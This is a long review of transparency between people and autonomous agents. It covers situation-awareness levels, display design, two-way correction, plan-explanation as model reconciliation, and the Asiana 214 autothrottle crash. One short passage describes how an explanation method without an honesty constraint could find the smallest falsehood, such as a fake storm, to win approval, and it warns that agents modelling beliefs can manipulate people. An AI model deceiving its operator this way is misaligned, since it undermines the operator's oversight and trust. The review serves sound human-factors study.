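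So "Level 2 information" can mean different things in two papers, or even within one research programme. In the first experiment with the soldiers' robot, hazards on the map counted as SAT 2, while in a later one the robot's perception of its surroundings counted as SAT 1. Anyone comparing results has to look at what was on the screen.

The last row is the framework's most useful addition. Sanneman and Shah distinguish two ways of using such information. In forward simulation, a person changes something and finds out what would follow. For example, if the drone diverts to a site 5 km away, it will land with 20.5% remaining. In backward reasoning, the person starts from the result they want and finds out what it would require. To reach the laboratory with its reserve intact, the drone would have to use no more than about 3.1% per kilometre. The operator can learn from a forecast for the current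 plan that she has a problem, but she needs forward simulation or backward reasoning to solve it.

### Transparency during the task, explanation afterwards

Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, distinguishes explainability from transparency, terms that other writers often use interchangeably. In her account, explainability is often retrospective, concentrates on why a system did something, and is provided separately from the system's output. Transparency is provided in real time as part of the operator's interface and covers much more, including what the system does and does not know, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead.

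Endsley argues in the webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that transparency about the present and the near future best supports SA, while explanation mainly builds mental models. During the flight, the drone's operator needs to know that there is a headwind and how it will affect the battery. The next morning she might study how the software works out the wind from the battery's rate of use. This comes too late to help with that flight, but she will understand the next warning faster and know when to doubt it.

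Both sides of the division include "why", so they differ less in content than in when the person receives the information and what they use it for. A reason shown on the screen during the flight is SAT 2, while the same reason in a report afterwards is an explanation. Sanneman and Shah use "explanation" for all of this information, including a plain account of what the system is doing now.

People disagree about how much an agent should tell a person during a task. The National Academies committee reports one view that real-time transparency will matter more as systems learn and operators' mental models of them go out of date. The opposing view is that people in demanding military settings have no attention to spare for assessing an agent, so they should learn how it works beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing.

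Both can be right, depending on how much time the person has. The drone's operator has several minutes in which a reason might change her decision. A fighter pilot whose aircraft automatically pulls up just before it would hit the ground has no time to consider a reason, and needs to have understood the system before take-off.

### Turning the levels into displays

The software's reasons may be no use to an operator until somebody puts them into a usable form. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, separate this work from that of algorithm researchers, who make a model explainable. Data scientists turn the model's output into words or pictures, and interface designers fit those to the user's task.

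SAT 1 information is the easiest to show graphically. A map can show where the agent is and where it plans to go. In one prototype for controlling unmanned vehicles, a proposed route appears as a dashed line and becomes solid once the operator confirms it, so the operator can see at a glance whether a route has been confirmed.

Reasons are harder to convey because they usually involve comparing alternatives. Suppose an agent sends a distant vehicle to a target instead of a nearer one. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell in which the vehicles that would arrive soonest have the largest icons, and those with the wrong equipment look faint. The operator sees a large, faint icon next to the target and understands that the agent passed over the nearer vehicle because it has the wrong equipment. For trade-offs between aims, Cha and colleagues describe sliders labelled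 "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" that share a fixed total of 100 units. Raising one lowers the others, and the robot's route changes on the map as the operator moves the sliders.

A display can also do a calculation for its user, replacing a demanding mental task with a perceptual one. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist of display design, and colleagues call this predictive aiding. In another of Kilgore and Voshell's proposals, a display shows a vehicle's fuel as a stack of blocks, with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. When the operator considers a new plan, the blocks the plan would use light up, and any below the line turn red. Cha and colleagues describe a similar design for drones. A yellow line on the map means the drone could reach its next waypoint but not get back to its ground station, and a red line means it could not reach the waypoint.

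The operator who had only "38%" and "9 km" would get her answer from such a picture without doing any division. Flach's suggestion of a ring round the drone works the same way. Both come from ecological interface design, a tradition that Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente began in the late 1980s. It aims to make the limits of a situation directly visible.

Uncertainty is the hardest thing to show. People misjudge probabilities, especially near the ends of the scale. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks slight, yet it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, though they acknowledge that the research on the best method is far from clear. Designers have tried showing uncertainty with hollow circles, blurred icons and wide margins around a predicted path.

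Users have to learn graphic codes, and the same code can mean different things on different displays. Faintness means "wrong equipment" in Kilgore and Voshell's scheme, but "uncertain" in a display that Cha and colleagues describe. Chen and colleagues list the reverse, greater opacity, as a sign of uncertainty. An operator who moves between these displays could easily misread one. Codes are also harder to learn when each symbol carries more information. One experimental icon combined five kinds of evidence about trust and risk, and Chen and colleagues objected that it had too many variants to remember and that some looked almost alike.

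Text takes longer to read than a symbol, but it can give the reason for uncertainty. If a vehicle is drawn faintly on a map, the operator can see that something about it is in doubt, and a line of text can add that nobody knows the condition of the road near the east gate. The planning agent's display could include such text because its users had two minutes for each decision. The robot's display was a few icons that a soldier who might come under fire could take in at a glance.

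### Working back from the person's decisions

The SAT model gives a designer categories, but not the particular facts to put in them. For those, Endsley's method of SA-oriented design starts with the person's job. Its first stage, goal-directed task analysis, has three steps:

1. List the person's main goals, and the smaller goals that make them up.
2. For each smaller goal, list the decisions that the person has to make.
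3. For each decision, list what the person must perceive, understand and project.

Endsley has applied the method to automated driving in a Tesla. The driver at the junction, whose car steers and brakes by itself, shows how the reasoning goes. One goal is to cross without a collision, and one decision under it is whether to leave the braking to the car. An analysis of that decision might give this list:

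| Level of SA | About the road | About the car's automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A van is waiting to turn; the road is wet | It is switched on; it has detected the van |
| 2 | The van's driver is looking for a gap; stopping will take longer | It is treating the van as a hazard; it has allowed for the wet road |
| 3 | The van will probably go when the light changes | It will brake, and at what point |

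The driver can see what is in the middle column through the windscreen, so the display needs to supply little beyond the right-hand column. It does not need to show the software's confidence in each parked car, because that would not change this decision. An outline round the van and a mark on the road where braking will begin might show most of what is needed.

The information a person needs depends on their job, so two people working with the same agent can need different displays. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a rover that searches another planet for water under the supervision of an engineer and a scientist. The engineer needs to see how far the rover can travel on its remaining charge. The scientist needs to know which features led the rover to classify a rock as it did, and how different lighting would change the result. Both need to know which scientific task comes next.

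The list also provides the questions for SAGAT, which Sanneman and Shah recommend using to check whether an explanation has worked. Researchers could freeze the simulation and ask the engineer for the rover's battery level, then how much power it needs to reach the next site, then whether it can get there and still do its work.

Task analysis can miss things people need to be told, though, because it depends on people who know the job but may not know how a new agent can fail. A driver who has never heard that a system can stop detecting a stationary van would not think to list it. The SAT model starts from the agent, so a designer who goes through the software's goals, constraints and uncertainties one by one may catch such omissions. Sanneman and Shah regard the two approaches as complementary. It seems sensible to combine them by using task analysis to choose the content and SAT to check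 it for gaps.

### Risks that experiments can test

Everything an agent tells a person takes time and attention to absorb, and some of it may mislead them. Each risk implies a prediction that an experiment could refute.

If disclosure overloads people, adding a level should raise their workload and make them miss more of what is happening elsewhere. Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount to read, but thought a display that does the operator's calculations could offset some of the increase. A fair test would therefore compare two displays with the same content, one showing it as separate figures and the other as an integrated picture. It would also have to measure situation awareness of the surroundings, because an operator might understand her drone well but fail to notice another aircraft.

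If reasons slow people down, decisions should take longer with SAT 2 than without it. The few early studies that the 2018 paper cites have conflicting results on this. A delay does no harm if the person uses the time to catch an error, but it matters when there is a deadline, so experimenters need to set one and count the decisions that miss it.

The most serious risk is that good reasons make bad advice more convincing. According to the National Academies committee, explanations can lead people to rely too much on automation even when they contain no substantive new information. Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help operators match their trust to an agent's reliability, rather than always increase it. They expected an operator who could see that an agent was unreliable to trust it less.

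Average scores can hide this problem. Suppose an agent gives advice 100 times and is right 90 times, and that people who reject wrong advice then choose correctly:

| | Right advice accepted (of 90) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| With reasons | 89 | 9 | 90 |

When the agent gives its reasons, people make five more correct decisions overall, but they accept nine of the ten wrong recommendations instead of five. If the agent's mistakes are the dangerous cases, the display has made the work less safe. Experimenters need to include enough wrong recommendations to detect this effect, and they need to report those trials separately. They should also record what people do after rejecting a wrong recommendation, since Chen and colleagues point out that an operator can correctly override an agent and then choose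 another wrong answer.

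## What a person should tell an agent, and how the two keep a shared picture

An operator who rejects a drone's recommendation usually has a reason. She may have seen something the drone's sensors missed or care about something its software doesn't account for. Unless she can enter that reason into the software, it will plan the next flight from the same incomplete information and probably recommend the same thing again.

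Endsley's argument therefore implies that the person must also give the agent facts, intentions, reasons and expectations. Researchers have studied this reverse channel much less than displays. Holder, Huang and colleagues note in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that few studies examine how information flows from users back to the agent.

### What each side needs to know about the other

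The US Air Force report gives a symmetrical list of items for the two sides to share, arranged by Endsley's levels:

| Level | What the person needs to know about the agent | What the agent needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Validity of its data; automation status; task assignments; task status; current goals | Validity of her data; automation status; task assignments; task status; current goals |
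| 2. Comprehension | How its tasks affect the person's tasks, the system and environment, and the goals; whether it can perform its assigned tasks | How her tasks affect the agent's tasks, the system and environment, and the goals; whether she can perform her assigned tasks |
| 3. Projection | Its strategies and plans; its projected actions | Her strategies and plans; her projected actions |

"Automation status" appears on both sides. The equivalent for the person is presumably whether she is present, alert and free to act, since the report says elsewhere that each side should keep track of the other's status and capabilities.

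The right-hand column is the less familiar one. If the drone's operator is relying on a wind forecast from early this morning, the software needs to treat her wind estimate with caution (validity of data). If she is busy landing another aircraft, she cannot take over this one (ability to perform her tasks). If she plans to send a second drone along the same valley, the first may have to change its route (plans). The Air Force report also lists questions a person has to answer about an agent, such as whether it is getting good data and whether it is in a situation it can handle. According to the report, the agent may need to make the same assessments of the person.

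The list puts plans at Level 3, as Sanneman and Shah do, while the SAT model puts them at SAT 1. A plan concerns future actions, but which plan the software has adopted is a fact about the present, so the level is partly a matter of convention.

Holder and colleagues describe how Holder and Wang worked out the particular facts for one job, for software that would act as a junior cyber-security analyst. They first mapped what information the software would need and produce at each level, and how uncertain that information would be. Then they determined how the human analyst would need to interact with that information to reach her own understanding at all three levels.

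### Correcting goals, reasoning and projections

The SAT model originally covered only what an agent discloses. In 2018 its developers extended it to two-way exchange in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, calling the new version the dynamic SAT model. It divides an agent's decision-making into goals and actions, reasoning, and projections, and connects the three with loops.

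The forward loop runs from goals to projections. The goal determines which constraints the agent has to consider and which outcomes are possible, and any change in the reasoning changes the expected outcome. In the feedback loop, which runs the other way, the agent revises its reasoning or makes a new plan when events differ from the projection.

In the paper's example, a vehicle has to visit a tree and a sign. It chooses the tree first, so it reasons about how to get there, and its projection includes reaching the tree but not the sign. An obstruction on the way alters the projection. For the second leg, the vehicle plans a route that avoids the obstruction, but it gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its position no longer matches its projection, so it adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud.

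The person has what the paper calls a "privileged loop" into this process. She can change the plan, question the reasoning or supply information about the outcome at any time. Because the components are connected, one correction can have wide effects. If she reports the mud before the vehicle sets off, the vehicle's projection for that route changes from arriving to getting stuck, and it has to plan a different one.

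In another example from the paper, an agent reports that its plan accounts for constraints x, y and z. The person knows that z is unimportant, either from the mission's requirements or from an intelligence report that the agent does not have, so she instructs the agent to ignore z.

For the drone, x might be the 10% battery reserve, y the laboratory's closing time, and z a rule against flying over a school. The operator knows the school is closed for the holidays, so she drops z and the drone takes a shorter route. If the software had shown her only the route, she might not have realised it was avoiding the school. People have to see an agent's reasoning to correct it, which is an argument for SAT 2 independent of trust.

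The drone's software also needs her reason. If it records only "ignore z", it may keep sending drones over the school when lessons start again. With "ignore z because the school is closed until September", the software can withdraw the instruction in September. Holder and colleagues raise the same issue about disagreements in general, asking whether a system has any way to pass on the "why" for future cases.

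The person can also be wrong, so it helps if she sees what her correction would do before it takes effect. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) describe two ways to do this in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, another US Army report. In their example, an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot is running late and the task has become more urgent. The operator can make the agent give more weight to timeliness and inspect the plan it then produces. Or she can propose her own plan, such as sending an aircraft, and have the agent work out the consequences.

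Some evidence favours letting the person propose first. According to the Air Force report, decision aids that critique a person's choice have worked much better than those that recommend one, because a critique comes too late to bias the choice. The 2018 paper cites a flight-planning study by Smith, McCoy and Layton in which the computer made a poor recommendation, and 36% of the participants who saw it before exploring the options themselves chose it.

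### How a machine can hold a model of the person's picture

To work out what the operator needs to hear, the drone's software has to estimate what she already believes. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue that an agent needs at least an approximate model of the person's task and goals to anticipate what she will need. It also needs at least an approximate version of her model of the agent's task and goals to predict which of its actions will surprise her.

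The software can do all of this without understanding people as another person would. In automated planning, a model is a structured list of the facts that hold at the start, the goals, and the available actions, each with its cost, its effects and the conditions that must hold before the agent can take it. The software can keep a second copy of the list for the operator and change the entries where it estimates that her model differs. If its own copy contains "headwind" and its copy of her model contains "still air", it has a usable representation of their disagreement.

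Filling in the second copy is harder because no sensor can measure it. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss several approaches, including keeping multiple possible models when the software cannot determine which is right, and starting from the model of a typical user. The software can also learn from how people react to its plans.

An agent can also show a person its picture of her and let her correct it. The Army's simulated robot, which carries supplies for an infantry squad, had a display with an icon showing its estimate of what the soldiers were doing. A soldier who saw "resting" while the squad was under fire would know at once that the robot's next decision would be based on a mistake. Soldiers could not correct the estimate in that prototype, but the researchers planned to add controls for this later.

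### Explanation as a small change to the person's model

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, used this pair of models to define an explanation mathematically. They objected to programs that justify a plan only by their own model, and called this kind of justification a "soliloquy". The listener may judge the plan by a different model, and a justification that ignores the difference will not help her.

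Call the agent's model Mᴿ and the person's model, as the agent represents it, Mᴴ. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and it is infinite if the plan fails to reach the goal. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that succeeds in M. A plan needs explaining when it is the best available in the agent's model but not in the person's:

C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but C(π, Mᴴ) > C*(Mᴴ)

An explanation is a set of changes to Mᴴ, all of them taken from Mᴿ, that reduces the gap between the cost of π and the cost of the best plan. It is complete if it closes the gap, so that in the changed model M′

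C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

A minimally complete explanation is the shortest one that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model as well as in the robot's own. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) uses the same test, which is met when the robot's plan costs no more than the best plan in the person's model.

Suppose the drone has 50% of its charge left and is 9 km from the laboratory in still air. Its software has data showing a storm on the direct route, and the operator has not heard about the storm. Taking the charge used as the cost, the two models give:

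| Route | Cost in the operator's model | Cost in the drone's model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 9 km | 27% | Infinite (blocked by the storm) |
| Round the storm, 11 km | 33% | 33% |

The drone takes the longer route, which looks to the operator like a waste of 6 percentage points (33 − 27). If the software adds "there is a storm on the direct route" to her model, the direct route is impossible in that model too, so the detour becomes the most efficient plan and the gap falls to zero.

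Suppose the drone's camera has also failed and she does not know that either, so the models differ there too. The camera does not affect the route, so a minimally complete explanation leaves it out, while a list of every difference between the models would include it. Describing only the actions in the drone's plan would tell her too little, because the storm affects the direct route, which the drone is not flying. She could learn everything about the detour and still not see why it was necessary.

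The shortest explanation can leave the person with a fragile understanding, as an example from Chakraborti and colleagues shows. A Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The user doesn't know about either requirement, or that tucking the arm meets both. He expects the robot to pick up the block, move and put it down, and wonders why it tucks its arm before moving.

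One correction is enough to explain the robot's plan to the user, namely that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. But if he later learns that the torso must also be low, he will conclude that the plan cannot work, because he still thinks tucking moves only the arm. If the explanation had included the fact that tucking also lowers the torso, nothing else he learned about the robot would have undermined it. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. It takes more effort to understand, but is probably worth it for somebody who will work with the robot every day.

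Finding the shortest explanation can be slow. With 20 differences between the models there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible sets of changes, and the program must solve a planning problem to test each one. The researchers' search therefore first tries differences that affect the actions in either the robot's plan or the one the person expects.

Chakraborti and colleagues' definition also makes two strong assumptions, that the software has the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the machine. An operator who knows about the storm may still object to the detour if she misjudges its length. An empirical follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), acknowledges that even with a model of the user, it is hard to allow for her cognitive abilities and unspoken preferences. Several explanations may also have the same minimal length.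 *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some of these more than others, although they were equivalent in theory. The software can weight changes differently, but someone has to find out the right weights.

An agent can also avoid having to explain its plan by choosing one the person already expects. This is sensible if the expected plan is only slightly worse than the best one. It does not help the drone, whose operator expects it to fly through a storm.

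The method requires every change to come from the agent's own model. Without that rule, the same search would find the smallest falsehood that makes a plan look good. For example, software could get a wasteful detour approved by reporting a storm that doesn't exist. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to this kind of deception and warn that an agent that can model people's beliefs can also manipulate them.

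### When the person corrects the agent

The same example works in reverse. A colleague at the laboratory phones the operator to say that the storm has passed. Her plan, the direct route, is now the best in her model but impossible in the drone's. She looks for the smallest change to the drone's model that would make her plan the best one there too. That change again involves the storm, which she deletes. The software recalculates, the direct route uses 27% again, and the drone lands with 23% instead of 17%.

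The operator can do this without any mathematics by asking a question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a question such as "Why go round instead of straight on?" as an extra constraint on the planner. The drone's planner would look for a plan that goes straight on and report that none exists because of the storm. The operator would then know which entry to correct.

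In their 2017 formulation of model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues treat the agent's model as the standard and change only the person's model. They mention that the person may instead negotiate to have the agent's model updated, but they do not work out how. Reconciliation can show where the two models disagree without establishing which is right, and both may be wrong even when they match.

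If the software wrongly keeps the storm in its model, the drone's flight uses an extra 6 percentage points of charge, but if the operator wrongly deletes it, she may lose the drone and the samples. Neither her authority nor the conflicting data should alone decide whether the software accepts her correction. The software could show her that its weather data are 40 minutes old and prompt her to say how recent her information is. If her colleague is looking at a clear sky, the correction should stand. This exchange concerns the validity of data, the first item on both sides of the Air Force list.

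### When to speak and when to ask

Either the person or the agent can push information, which means sending it without being asked, or pull it by requesting it from the other. Barnes and colleagues cite the team researcher Nancy Cooke, who argues that good teamwork depends more on effective interaction than on having a lot of shared knowledge. By that standard, knowing when to push and when to ask matters as much as what the messages contain.

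People on experienced teams often share information without being asked, because they can tell what a colleague is about to need. Holder and colleagues cite research by Huang and others indicating that agents are less able than people to recognise when someone needs information she has not asked for. Asking the agent avoids this difficulty, but only if the person already suspects a problem.

One proposal is to let a communications manager choose what to send and when. This part of the software tracks the current goals, the progress of the plan and the person's state. The goals determine whether a fact matters, and the progress of the plan determines how soon it will matter. The person's state, such as her workload or what she is looking at, determines how much an interruption would disrupt her.

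In principle such a manager could weigh each message as follows:

value of sending now = chance that she does not know × loss if she does not know − cost of interrupting her

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the operator is unaware of the headwind, and that a drone forced down in a field would take her 30 minutes to recover. The message saves her 6 minutes on average and takes ten seconds to read, so the manager should send it. If there is the same chance that she has missed a minor fault that would delay her by 20 seconds after landing, the message saves an average of 4 seconds, less than it takes to read, and can wait for the flight report. The harm from interrupting her also depends on what she is doing, since a ten-second interruption might not matter while she is drinking coffee but might be serious while she is landing another drone by hand.

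A manager can hold an important message until she is free, provided it can calculate how long the message can wait. On the headwind flight, the drone can fly 8 km before it uses its reserve. Suppose the farm track is 5 km directly behind it. Each further kilometre towards the laboratory also adds a kilometre to the return, so the drone can go only 1.5 km further and still reach the track without using its reserve. (This cautiously assumes that it uses as much charge per kilometre on the way back.) At a kilometre a minute, the warning can wait 90 seconds.

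The software could not calculate that limit, because the track is not on its map. This is a reason to push forecasts of trouble early, even if some interruptions prove unnecessary. The software could also ask her for a landing site within range, which would alert her to the problem.

### What gets in the way

Much of what an agent needs from a person is her intent, which people rarely state in full. Barnes and colleagues compare this with a military commander's intent, an overall objective rather than a specific plan. Subordinates who know the objective can abandon the plan when a better one appears. But the objective usually has conflicting parts, such as taking a position quickly and losing as few people as possible, and an agent has to know how much of one to give up for the other.

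In IMPACT, a US military project for directing several unmanned vehicles, the operator chooses a general type of mission, called a play, and sets priorities such as timeliness. The software then generates plans and shows how well each one meets those priorities. The operator can see from the results whether the software has applied the priorities as she meant them, and change the priorities if it hasn't.

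Language can also introduce errors. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a person telling a robot to "put a glass of water down". A robot that follows only the words might drop the glass or leave it on the floor, while a person would look for a table. One remedy is Controlled English, a restricted form of English with a specialised vocabulary for one field. It reduces ambiguity, but communication may fail when something happens that the vocabulary does not cover. Agents built on language models accept much freer wording, but they must work out what the speaker wants.

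Buttons and dials leave less room for misunderstanding than sentences do. Holder and colleagues describe an image-recognition system whose users wanted to adjust the balance between missing fewer targets and raising fewer false alarms. Users can express that preference more exactly with a dial than with a sentence, but only if the designer foresaw that they would want to.

Every contribution also takes effort from the person. Suppose an operator has ten drones, each of which sends her a question every five minutes, and she needs 20 seconds to answer each one. Answering takes 200 seconds of every 300, or two-thirds of her time, leaving only a third for other work such as reading a map. A sensor that estimates her workload, or software that infers her plans from what she clicks, requires no effort from her but can be wrong without her noticing. A reasonable compromise is for the software to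 act on such guesses when a mistake would do little harm, and to ask her about the few on which the choice of plan depends.

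## Accident reports and systems in service

Pilots, drivers and robotaxi companies already rely on partly autonomous machines, whose failures are a first test of Endsley's argument. If the trouble with status information is that people cannot tell what it means, most failures should involve people who saw the facts but misunderstood them. The best-known count of pilots' errors does not show this pattern.

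### What pilots got wrong

Debra Jones and Endsley published that count in 1996, in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*. Their material came from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database to which pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report incidents. They identified 262 SA errors in the reports and sorted them by level and then by cause. The shares, rounded, were:

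| Level | What went wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | The information was there, but the person did not attend to it | 35% |
| 1. Perception | The information was not available | 13% |
| 1. Perception | The information was hard to see or hear | 11% |
| 1. Perception | The person misperceived it | 9% |
| 1. Perception | The person perceived it and then forgot it | 8% |
| 2. Comprehension | All causes | 20% |
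| 3. Projection | All causes | 3% |

Perception accounts for 76% of the errors. The largest group, failures to attend to available information, is bigger than comprehension and projection combined. This weakens the case for adding interpretations and forecasts to a display, because explaining a figure will not help a pilot who has not looked at it.

The levels in the table describe where a person's awareness failed, though, not what a message should contain. For example, if the drone's operator did not know about the detour round the storm, that would count as a Level 1 error under this scheme because the information was not available to her, even though the information she lacked was the drone's plan.

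Some errors are also more likely than others to be reported, because people can report only the mistakes they discover. A controller may alert a pilot who overlooks an altitude limit within a minute, while a pilot who misjudges a storm and lands safely may never learn of the mistake. The database also leaves out flights on which pilots missed the same things and nothing happened, so the percentages show how common each kind of error is among reported errors, not how dangerous it is.

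A failure to look can itself result from a misunderstanding. A pilot who wrongly believes that the automation is controlling the speed has little reason to check the speed, and an analyst who later reads the report may record only the missed check. Errors involving cockpit automation modes often arise this way.

### Mode errors

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. On a Boeing 777, for example, pressing the "flight level change" button makes the aircraft climb or descend toward the altitude selected on the control panel. A pilot who presses it to descend, having forgotten that the selected altitude is above the aircraft, has made a mode error. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats such errors as breakdowns of the person and the machine together, because they require both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a device that responds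 differently to the same input.

Sarter and Woods did much of the early research. Their NASA report (1993) combined pilots' experiences with flight management computers and an experiment on how well pilots understood them. Most of the difficulties they observed came from pilots losing track of the mode or from gaps in their mental models. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, they argue that as designers make automation more flexible by adding modes, people have to know more about each mode and need more attention to track which one is active and what it is doing.

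Systems usually display the active mode as status information. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* attributes mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding how the machine behaves in it, and predicting what the machine will do. These three difficulties correspond closely to Endsley's three levels, and a label such as "HOLD" on a screen helps only with the first. Hutchins, in *The integrated mode management interface*, similarly holds that managing modes includes understanding their consequences and anticipating the changes that the automation makes by itself.

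### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 flown by Asiana Airlines struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, and the aircraft had no fault that would explain the crash. Roger Cox, one of the investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation worked exactly as designed.

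A trainee captain was flying. He had almost 10,000 hours in the air but only about 33 in the 777, and outside a simulator he had never landed one by eye without electronic guidance on the descent path. The captain beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer watched from a third seat. NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this account of how the crew lost automatic control of the speed:

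1. The aircraft was too high, about 3.5 nautical miles from the runway. The trainee selected flight level change, intending to descend faster.
2. Less than a minute earlier he had set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they abandoned the landing. The aircraft was at about half that height, so the autopilot began a climb and the autothrottle, which moves the engines' thrust levers, added power.
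3. The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Because he had overridden the levers, the autothrottle changed to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots noticed the change.

Boeing provided the HOLD mode so that a pilot could adjust the engines by hand without first switching off the autothrottle. In HOLD, the autothrottle's motors disengage and the thrust levers stay where the pilot leaves them. According to Cox, the word HOLD appeared in green on a display in front of each pilot.

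The crew had one more chance to restore automatic speed control when the trainee asked for the flight directors, which show steering guidance on the pilots' screens, to be off. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the investigators' slides for the board, explains that the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed if both pilots' flight director switches had been off at once. The two switches were never off together, and the Boeing manuals did not mention this effect.

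The aviation writer James Albright reproduces the official report's history of the flight, which lets readers follow the aircraft's speed. The crew's target was 137 knots.

| Time | Height | Airspeed | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:33 | About 1,400 ft | About 167 knots | The autothrottle changes to HOLD |
| 11:26:55 | 1,000 ft | 151 knots | The aircraft is still too high |
| 11:27:15 | 500 ft | 137 knots | The speed is on target, with the engines at idle |
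| 11:27:24 | 331 ft | 130 knots | The aircraft is slightly below the correct path |
| 11:27:31 | 219 ft | 122 knots | Four red lights beside the runway show that it is far too low |
| 11:27:39 | 124 ft | 114 knots | A caution alert sounds |
| 11:27:43 | About 90 ft | About 110 knots | The instructor says "speed" and pushes the levers forward |

(The figures in the first row are estimates from the readings just before and after.)

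The airspeed was right only momentarily at 500 feet, where Asiana's pilots had to decide whether an approach was stable. The aircraft had lost 14 knots in the previous 20 seconds, and with the engines at idle it was bound to lose more. Projecting that trend forward another 16 seconds gives an alarmingly low speed of about 126 knots, and the actual speed by then was 122.

By the time the instructor added power, the engines could not speed up soon enough for the aircraft to climb away.

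### What the crew thought the autothrottle was doing

Soon after the crash, all three pilots told investigators they believed the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and kept the selected speed. Lacagnina (2014), in *Mismanaged Descent*, quotes the trainee's belief that the autothrottle was "always working".

He was nearly right, because the 777 has a feature that pilots call "wake-up", which turns the autothrottle on when the speed drops too low. With the flaps as they were, it would have acted at 124 knots, 8 knots below the reference landing speed of 132. The aircraft slowed below 124 knots more than ten seconds before the instructor touched the levers. But wake-up does not work in HOLD, and the trainee did not know this.

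The same display had shown HOLD about five minutes earlier, when the controller cleared the flight for its approach. It was harmless then because the autopilot was keeping the speed by raising or lowering the nose. After the trainee disconnected the autopilot, HOLD meant that no automatic system was controlling the speed. A pilot therefore had to know the state of the autopilot to tell whether HOLD was safe or dangerous. This closely parallels the drone whose battery reads 38% in still air and in a headwind.

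Wayne Rosenkrans (2015), in *Lasting Impact*, reports a talk by Cox and William Bramble, another of the investigators. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low airspeed, and the trainee took at least 24. Bramble's explanation was that the crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the airspeed and gave their attention to other tasks. They had to ask for permission to land, finish a checklist and stop the aircraft from sinking below its path.

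By Jones and Endsley's method of counting, flight 214 would contribute at least two Level 1 errors, because the crew missed both the change to HOLD and the fall in speed. A wrong mental model, which belongs to Level 2, led to both errors. Some of the 35% of errors in their largest group may have similar causes, but the number can't be determined from the table.

### What the display lacked and what the pilots lacked

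The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* gives the probable cause as four failures by the crew: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, monitoring the airspeed inadequately, and abandoning the landing too late. The first contributing factor it lists is the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described poorly.

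Two gaps were in the display and its alerts. The display showed the mode, HOLD, but not its consequence, so a pilot who saw the word still had to know that nothing was protecting the airspeed. The low-airspeed warning came late because Boeing had designed it to prevent stalls in cruise, where there is height to spare. The NTSB recommended alerts that account for height and engine response time. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), it also asked the Federal Aviation Administration to review how the 777 controls airspeed and to develop guidance on more intuitive interfaces.

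Training also helps explain the wrong mental model. Cox reports that many 777 pilots did not realise the autothrottle could become dormant. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, Asiana's training slides left it out, and the simulator lesson showed wake-up working but not when it would fail. One instructor had run into the exception several times and warned his students, including this trainee, but his warning never reached the manuals and nobody asked Boeing about it. Asiana also encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, so they had little practice controlling speed by hand.

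Asiana's procedures required the trainee to call out each mode he selected. He did not call out flight level change, and the instructor, who was busy with the flaps, did not notice the change. A callout from the trainee might have alerted him to it when the display did not.

The airline and the manufacturer stood to benefit from different interpretations of this evidence. Before the final report, Asiana admitted that its pilots had failed to maintain a safe speed but said the aircraft gave "inadequate" warning that the autothrottle had stopped maintaining it, according to AIN (2014). The airline also cited earlier concerns about the design among US and European officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014).

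A fuller message might not have saved the aircraft, because the crew overlooked several displays that were already complete. The airspeed was on the instrument panel, and the lights beside the runway were in view for most of the approach. The navigation screen had an arc marking where the aircraft would reach its selected altitude, a Level 3 display that could have shown them much earlier that they were too high. They might also have missed a line reading "speed not controlled" in the same small area as HOLD. An alert that interrupts the crew is more likely to be noticed, which is presumably why the NTSB asked for one.

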